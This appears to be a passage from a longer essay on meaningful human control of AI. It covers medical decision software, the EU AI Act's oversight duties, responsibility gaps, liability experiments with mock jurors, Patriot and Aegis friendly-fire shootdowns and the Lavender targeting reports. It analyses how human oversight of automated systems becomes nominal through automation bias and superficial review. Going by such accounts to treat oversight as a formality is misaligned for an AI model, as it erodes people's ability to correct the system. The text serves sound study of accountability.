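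Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approach a dispute about weapons in the same way. Some writers insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures when planning a mission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control in advance, but they doubt that commanders who follow today's procedures would understand autonomous weapons well enough or feel responsible enough for what the weapons do.

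### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into engineering requirements, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that are more practical. The Utah pilot, in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, shows what each could mean in medicine.

1. The system stays within an explicit domain that covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. Utah's list of permitted drugs leaves out controlled substances, although the chatbot could presumably process those too.
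2. People and the system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. A patient may answer "no change" to a question about their health and mean "nothing dramatic". If the software takes this to rule out every new symptom, the two representations conflict.
3. The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility. A physician who reviews a small sample of renewals after the event has no such control over the rest.
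4. The system's actions link back to decisions by people who knew that they were morally responsible. If a renewal harms a patient, the records should show who put that drug on the list and who set the rules for renewing it.

For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a simple ordering from earlier research:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to change, or have authority over more than they are able to control. A manager who approves an AI's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has full authority over the decisions but very little ability to control them. If doctors lose skill or stop paying attention, their ability falls while their authority and responsibility stay the same, so an arrangement that was fair when they started using the software may be unfair five years later.

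This property also adds something missing from the original account. Tracking mostly concerns results, and tracing mostly concerns understanding and responsibility. Neither directly requires that a person be able to take over the task, which is a separate part of control.

### What the control is for

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, thinks much of the confusion arises because people ask for control without saying why they want it, and distinguishes five purposes. The table applies them to an invented example, software that ranks patients for the last free bed in intensive care.

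| Purpose | Arrangement that would serve it |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Whatever saves the most lives in tests, even if no doctor may change the ranking |
| Responsibility and accountability | A named person who understands the software well enough to answer for it, such as the official who approved it |
| Morality and dignity | A doctor who makes each final decision |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Patients or relatives who know about the ranking and can challenge it |
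| Institutional stability | A doctor whose visible presence makes people trust the hospital |

The arrangements that protect safety and dignity can conflict. If a trial found that doctors' changes to the ranking led to more deaths, safety would be a reason to stop the changes, but dignity would still be a reason to keep a doctor in charge. This conflict is likely where an AI is much more accurate than the people who can overrule it.

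The purposes also call for different explanations. Davidovic thinks that, for safety, some users need to know only when not to trust the system. To be responsible for the system, a person needs enough information to form a justified belief about what it will do.

Institutional stability differs from the other reasons for human control because the appearance of control alone can serve it. Davidovic takes no position on whether that is a good reason to involve a person. It seems a poor one in the hospital, because relatives would probably trust the hospital less if they discovered that the doctor never changed anything than if the hospital had told them at the start.

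### When reasons do not settle the choice

Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons favour one option, but Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that they often don't. Suppose two patients need the same kidney. One is younger and would benefit for longer, while the other has waited longer and is in more pain. Perhaps neither is the better choice, but they aren't exactly equal. If they were, a small extra reason, such as a slightly better tissue match, would decide the matter. Many people would feel torn even then.

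Software that gives every reason a numerical weight will nearly always rank one option first, but the precision may be artificial. The weighting also causes trouble for tracing. A doctor who has to explain why a younger patient got the kidney can mention age, but that doesn't explain why age counted for more than years of waiting.

Kozlovski suggests three directions for research. Systems could detect such cases and refer them to a person, though the systems would be much less useful if these cases are common. Designers could build in a way to choose, such as making a vague criterion more exact or letting someone commit to one of the options. Or philosophers could try to define meaningful control without giving reasons the central role.

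The objection weakens the tracking condition, but the condition still rules out some choices. Software that gave the kidney to someone whose body would certainly reject it would clearly fail. Where several choices are defensible, a public committee could commit to a rule, such as putting waiting time ahead of small differences in benefit. The software could then track the committee's decision, and the doctor could explain the rule to both patients. That seems fairer than referring each case to whichever doctor is on duty, who would have no better basis for choosing than the software and might treat similar patients differently.

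### Whether the concept works in medicine

Hille and colleagues reviewed 42 publications on meaningful human control in health and concluded that no robust concept existed. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 gave no purpose for the control. Only 8 publications mentioned tracking and tracing, and 28 devoted no more than two paragraphs to the subject.

Their search ended in September 2021, and later work is more specific. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) sets out five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces clinicians to automate, the system's output is traceable and explainable, patients know about the AI, and clinicians keep their authority. This standard is clearer, but it assumes that clinicians' judgement deserves priority, and in several experiments people made results worse by overruling an accurate AI. Omeljančiuk and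 colleagues partly allow for this by saying that refusing without justification to use a tool that reduces errors would be a failure of professional responsibility. They don't say how often a clinician may overrule such a tool before the same criticism applies.

In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that a system can't respond to a patient's reasons if nobody listens to the patient. Their example is NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. A long journey to a pharmacy can raise the score, although people in rural areas often have no choice. One woman with a high score was discharged without a chance to explain. She had endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, and it later turned out that her records included her pet's medication.

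A doctor could in principle have overruled the score, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report that doctors who prescribe opioids to high-scoring patients risk legal liability and even losing their licence, so the official advice works more like an order. The software therefore fails to track the doctors' reasons too, not just the patients'.

Better data would solve only part of this. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe how staff may treat patients as sources of data and ignore what they say. Patients who are repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in their own knowledge or decide that speaking up is pointless. A box for patients' comments would not help those who expect nobody to read it. How often NarxCare has these effects is partly conjecture, and the problem is probably smaller in radiology, where the diagnosis depends less on the patient's account. Still, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio identify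 a form of control that most research on clinical decision support leaves out. That research measures whether doctors can correct the AI, but not whether patients can.

### Article 14 and the case against oversight rules

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

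- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under the EU's AI Act, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's high-risk category includes many medical devices, credit scoring and some software that predicts reoffending. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems.

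These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the products.

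Article 14 covers a good deal of tracing, because it requires overseers who understand the system. It also covers taking over and, in individual cases, withdrawing the delegation. But enabling people to catch errors doesn't show that they do. The duty about automation bias looks especially weak, since even the physicians in Pakistan who were trained in AI did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

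Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies still make it look safe to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Davidovic cites an earlier article by Green and Amba Kak for a related worry, that people can't meaningfully oversee systems built to do things that people cannot. Hille and colleagues warn of a similar "labelling gap", in which labelling a system as under meaningful human control replaces an ethical assessment of whether to use it at all.

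Green's evidence comes from government, but the argument applies to much of medicine. A hospital could satisfy an oversight rule by assigning a doctor to approve an AI's output, even if that doctor misses most of its errors. The argument is weaker against the AI Act, because the Act also requires accuracy, data quality and risk management. Some overseers do catch errors, particularly when they can check something specific, and abolishing oversight would leave nobody to stop a system that had obviously failed.

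Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. A hospital could produce such evidence by planting errors among real cases and counting how many its doctors catch under normal time pressure. If they caught only a few, the hospital would have to show that the software was safe enough without their oversight, or not use it.

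## Who is responsible for a delegated decision

Green worries that agencies will blame a human overseer for an algorithm's mistakes. This worry assumes that somebody else deserves the blame, but some philosophers argue that when a machine learns and acts by itself, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm it causes.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. The argument runs roughly as follows:

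1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With ordinary machines, someone usually has this control. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes its own behavior, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do.
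4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or operates where there is no expert.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer might know that 97% of its elevators run close to their best. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't rule out errors.

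This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. A drug company can't predict which patient will react badly, but it is responsible for finding out how often patients do and warning doctors. Another of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies, has the same problem. Its designers deliberately made it raise false alarms rather than miss cancers, so they controlled the kind of error it made, even though they couldn't predict individual mistakes.

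Sparrow (2007), in a philosophy paper also called *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about war, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine made a choice they could not control or predict. The more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

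Sparrow's argument depends on the machine making its own choices. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, Sparrow accepts that the commander may be responsible for it, as for an artillery shell that lands off target. By that standard, a program that misreads scans leaves no gap in responsibility, because someone chose to use it knowing that it makes mistakes.

### Ways to close the gap

Whoever chooses to delegate a decision is responsible for taking a risk, but may not be to blame for the result. If a hospital adopts a program that misses fewer bleeds than its doctors do, and the program misses a patient's bleed, the hospital owes that patient an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it is hard to see what the hospital did wrong.

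Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone agree in advance to bear responsibility for a machine, in exchange for the prestige of an office. This ensures that somebody will answer for the harm. But promising to take the blame gives that person no more control over the machine, so if Matthias's first premise is right, they still won't deserve the blame.

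Organisations can also share responsibility. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an AI agent has no career or reputation to lose, so the consequences of its actions fall on the people and institutions around it. Liability gives those institutions a reason to be careful, but DeBardeleben argues that it will matter only after something has gone wrong unless they turn it into practical limits, such as independent approval of risky steps, before the agent acts.

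Other critics deny that there is a special problem. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's reasoning is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Even Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. Sparrow also accepts occasional cases like this but objects to weapons that would make them typical. How serious the gap is therefore depends largely on how common such cases become.

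### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in The Observer's *Moral crumple zones*). The column's examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

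A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about its drivers' complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. People in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault, but they also take the blame for other people's failures.

Sparrow's argument leaves an army with a choice between two mistakes, having nobody answer for wrongful deaths or punishing commanders for things they couldn't control. Naming a responsible person in advance closes this gap in responsibility, but unless that person also gets enough control, they become a "crumple zone" who takes the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

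### A missed bleed

Suppose a patient with a headache has a CT scan. A program reports no bleeding, and a radiologist looks at the scan and signs it off. The patient goes home with a thin bleed along the inside of the skull and suffers permanent brain damage. The program misses 8% of all bleeds but 40% of thin ones. When the hospital bought the program, managers raised each radiologist's quota from 60 scans a shift to 90.

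| Who | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The scan and the reason for it, but not the program's weakness with thin bleeds | The report on this patient |
| Hospital managers | The quota and the program's overall accuracy | Staffing, the order of reading, and whether to use the program |
| Developer's engineers | The weakness, which they mentioned in a technical appendix | The software and the warnings on the screen |
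| Regulator's reviewers | Test results for all bleeds combined | The conditions of approval, and whether the program stays on the market |

Nobody could have predicted the error on this particular scan, but that does not create a responsibility gap. The engineers could have put a warning where radiologists would see it, and the reviewers could have asked for results by type of bleed. The managers could have foreseen that hurried radiologists would miss more of what the program missed, because the same thing happens with breast-screening readers even in a study. The arrangement fails the tracing condition because nobody both understood the program and accepted responsibility for its effects, but several people could have fixed that.

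The radiologist's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) discusses a similar case, where a doctor relies on a program that missed a cancer. It applies the "principle of confidence", which lets people who work together trust each other to take due care until there are concrete signs that someone isn't. A doctor could rely on an AI in the same way, but would have a duty to contradict it when there were serious reasons to doubt it, and could be at fault for using it outside its approved purpose.

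This principle might partly excuse the radiologist if nothing about the patient was unusual, but not if the referral mentioned a recent fall and growing confusion. Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge that a doctor may have to check the AI's conclusion to find any sign that it is wrong. This applies to the radiologist, whom the hospital employs to look at the scan, not just to countersign the program's report.

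A small change to the story brings it closer to a real gap in responsibility. Suppose the program was good at finding thin bleeds until a scanner update altered the images in a way nobody could see, and everyone had made reasonable checks. Insurance could still compensate the patient, but nobody would be to blame. A drug with an unknown side effect can lead to the same result, so even this gap isn't unique to AI.

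### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Researchers led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or their family.

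| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The second row matches the missed bleed above. Half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist, and the difference from the group with no AI could easily be due to chance. So making the same mistake as the AI seems to do little to excuse a radiologist. But the jurors judged only the radiologist, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have divided the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer.

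Jurors were much harsher on radiologists when the AI had found the bleed, though less so if they knew how often its alarms were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein suggesting that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect". Error rates can also mislead jurors. If one scan in a hundred contains a bleed, a program that clears every scan will be wrong about only 1% of them, so the 1% figure that helped radiologists in this experiment could describe a useless program.

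In a later experiment, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result (Penn State Health News, *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). Nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

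An independent first reading, like those in ScreenTrustCAD, also gives the radiologist more control in practice. But it takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. So a hospital that allows only one reading may increase its radiologists' legal risk, even though the radiologists didn't make that decision.

### Why liability can encourage deference

Legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the United States, where juries usually decide such cases, and in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They rated from 1 to 7 how much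 they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same choice.

| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

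Every group rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German physicians, the difference was statistically significant only for the non-standard dose, and among other Germans only for the standard dose. The American ratings followed the same pattern that *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found.

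These experiments can't predict verdicts, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, but they do show why a doctor who fears a lawsuit might defer to AI. Suppose a radiologist is 99% sure that an alarm is false. If the radiologist dismisses it, there is a 1% chance that the patient has a bleed and the patient's lawyer can find the AI's correct warning on record. Ordering another scan removes most of that risk, and most of the burden falls on other people. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State Health News that patients face anxiety and unnecessary tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

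Fear of liability may make radiologists more likely to accept an AI's alarms than its all-clears. Following a false alarm usually leads to more tests, but a radiologist who follows a false all-clear can miss a bleed, and half of the mock jurors blamed the radiologist for this even though the AI had missed it too. Automation bias could still lead radiologists to accept both alarms and all-clears.

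### Who is liable now

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that legal doctrine traditionally places liability on clinicians, and that the law is still unclear on how developers, manufacturers and hospitals should share it. American courts often apply the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients about a drug or device by adequately warning their doctor. A central question in the missed-bleed case would be whether a line in a technical appendix is an adequate warning.

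The EU has shifted more of the risk to developers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to write into national law by December 9, 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after that date. Patients can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, showing that one is likely can be enough. One missed bleed wouldn't prove a defect, since even a good program misses some. The directive leaves the negligence of doctors and hospitals to national law.

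Developer liability is easiest to justify when no clinician interprets the result. Under American Medical Association policy, developers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and take measures such as carrying insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening program IDx-DR, has said it accepts this liability. That seems fair, because the company chose the program's referral threshold and the clinic can't change it. The clinic would still be at fault if it ignored a referral or photographed the wrong patient.

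A developer whose program advises doctors rather than decides for them can argue that the doctor who makes the final decision is responsible. The developer therefore has a financial reason to call its program an assistant, even if doctors hardly ever overrule the program.

### What clinicians expect

Clinicians do not expect to be relieved of responsibility when machines gain autonomy. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI agents that could organise and carry out parts of their work. One physician rejected the excuse "The AI did it, not me." A nurse said that after a mistake, patients would come to the staff, not the AI. Some participants also expected to lose control over their own work as systems decided more. The participants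 were volunteers, and most of what they said was prediction rather than experience with agents. Still, they describe the conditions for a moral crumple zone, in which people are blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) found that Belgian physicians also expected to answer for tools whose design they did not control. One radiologist said the software was not worth the money if radiologists still had to supervise everything and remain responsible. The radiologist would have preferred developers to take responsibility. The patients wanted a physician to be responsible, and were more willing to accept a physician's errors than an AI's, apparently because a physician could explain them.

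### Whether responsibility can be delegated

Di Nucci argues in the DataEthics interview that responsibility stays with people because machines are not responsible. The claim about machines is convincing, since a program can't compensate a patient or feel blame. Treating it as responsible would only excuse people.

However, responsibility can move between people. When Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for a misdiagnosis, the clinic using its program no longer has to bear all the legal risk. Responsibility also has several parts, which different people can hold, so one person doesn't have to take all the blame. After the missed bleed, the radiologist might owe the patient an explanation, the developer's insurer might pay compensation, and the managers might have a duty to lower the quota.

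Delegating control also changes what a person is responsible for. A doctor who hands a diagnosis to a program is less responsible for each result but more responsible for choosing the program well and noticing if it gets worse. Often the doctor does not choose the program. If managers choose it and limit the time the doctor has to check it, they take control from the doctor and should take a matching share of the responsibility.

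## Weapons

Hospital managers can limit the time a doctor has to check a machine's work. In war the enemy can limit it too, and a crew that checks for too long may be killed. The enemy also chooses when to attack and can study how the defence works. An attacker can fire many missiles at once if the defence needs slow human approval for every launch, or send cheap decoys if a computer fires at everything that looks like a missile.

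*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, lists several weapons that have been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions for decades, including the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. His *Patriot Wars* traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which the Army built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where it is much more likely to misidentify a target. The Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War Patriot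 had to engage ballistic missiles, which move too fast for direct human control, and the Army came to rely on it.

In March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

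The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide and had followed their rules of engagement. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, which presumably includes the interceptor's flight.

The crew could have held their fire, but they had almost no evidence independent of the computer's to show that it was wrong. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that its own crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider airspace picture.

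Waiting would probably have helped, because the inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system, and if the symbol had been right, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The officer hadn't realised that, under the new safeguard, the order amounted to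 approving a launch.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In the Tornado case, US investigators found no negligence and nobody was disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### A good missile defence that shot down friends

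The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But the other two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. The contrast arises because real threats were rare, which also explains the false sepsis alerts. If a system mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties will produce about four false targets. If it also detects nine real missiles, almost a third of its targets will be friendly aircraft. Crews could be right that Patriot seldom misidentified aircraft and still have good reason to doubt a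 particular symbol.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that this is enough without much better training, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Hawley reports that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications but did not make the training much longer. Soldiers still changed jobs before they became fully proficient.

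The military could withdraw the delegation, but doing so seriously weakened its defence against ballistic missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that permission. Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came.

Some of these problems seem to have persisted. The Defense Science Board had found that air-defence systems did not share enough information about the airspace. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a commentary on the 2026 US campaign against Iran, describes national systems that still operated alongside each other without a shared picture of the airspace. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses another mistaken shootdown, in which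 no one died. The cause of the shootdown was unclear, so it is not yet evidence against automation.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, but the Navy uses it differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two.

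| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Most automated setting | Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person stops it | The same |
| Practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help to identify an aircraft, even in an automated mode |
| Training | Drills that encouraged crews to trust the system | Warnings that equipment such as IFF may be faulty |
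| Best-known failure | Crews acted on wrong classifications | A crew misread correct information |

In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and expected an attack, reported a military aircraft descending.

Kahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither approach removes the risk. But a few disasters can't show which is safer, because the two systems faced different threats and amounts of friendly traffic. The two approaches may also lead to the same decision when time is short. A 1991 Navy manual warns about faulty IFF, but it also tells crews to assume a contact is an enemy if they are short of time and can't get the correct response. A crew following that rule with a minute to decide might also have fired at the Tornado.

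### Software that proposes targets

An air-defence weapon in automatic mode selects a target and fires at it. Targeting software only proposes people or buildings to attack, and a person decides whether to strike. Under the US definition, a weapon that attacks a target approved by a person in this way is not autonomous. The person may have hours to check the proposal, so a short review is often the army's choice rather than a result of the enemy's speed.

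The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham (2024, *‘Lavender’*) that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

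If officers spent 20 seconds on each name, checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or 21 hours each for ten officers. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking that each target is male would catch the women among them, but not the men Lavender had mistaken for militants.

The IDF, Israel's military, disputes this account. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to check targets independently and assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike. The IDF didn't say in its reply how long these checks took.

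Elliott (2024) argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the IDF's and the officers' accounts are partly compatible. In both, software gathers information about people, and humans formally approve the strikes. The IDF describes how the process was meant to work, while the officers describe how they used it under pressure. They therefore disagree mainly about what happened between the software's output and the strike.

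Elliott notes that the Israeli Air Force announced 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours (36 an hour) and guesses that about ten lawyers were available to review them at any time. If so, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is far more than 20 seconds but still little for a decision about a bombing. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review and warned against relying on anonymous sources. Some targets were also probably known before the war.

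*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Testimony from six officers with first-hand experience is serious evidence that superficial checks happened, but it can't show how common they were across the army.

A more accurate Lavender would have removed only some of the danger to civilians. Abraham's sources said that the army often attacked suspects at home at night, with their families present, and used another system to learn when the suspects had arrived. Attacks on correctly identified suspects could therefore still kill their families. Humans set the policy of attacking people at home.

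### What writers concluded in 2026

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that human approval of each strike indicates very little about the scale of the killing. By its own count, the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014 and at least 2.9 times as many a day. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026.

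It is harder to know how much of this resulted from AI. Ben Daniel quotes a report that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the chief of staff early in the war to "bring down buildings" and said he didn't care about targets. Without AI, the army might have carried out fewer strikes, or it might have bombed less selectively.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The IDF says its targeting complies with that law.

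### Experiments on advice and killing

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how experience with AI affects automation bias. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more experience and levelled off among those with the most.

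This suggests that a short course could replace distrust with overconfidence. But participants came to the experiment with different levels of experience, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern. They were also members of the public, and trained soldiers may behave differently.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), people saw brief images of targets and decided whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, which made their decisions much less accurate. Like those who fired on the Tornado, they had little besides the machine's advice to go on once the image disappeared. The experiment may therefore overstate how often people defer to a machine when they can look again.

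In one of two further experiments in *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023), people watched the start of a simulated moon landing and predicted whether it would succeed. They were right 68% of the time when a person was flying and 58% when an AI was, and did not realise that they were worse at predicting the AI. This matters for human control because a supervisor needs to recognise when a machine is about to fail to use a veto well.

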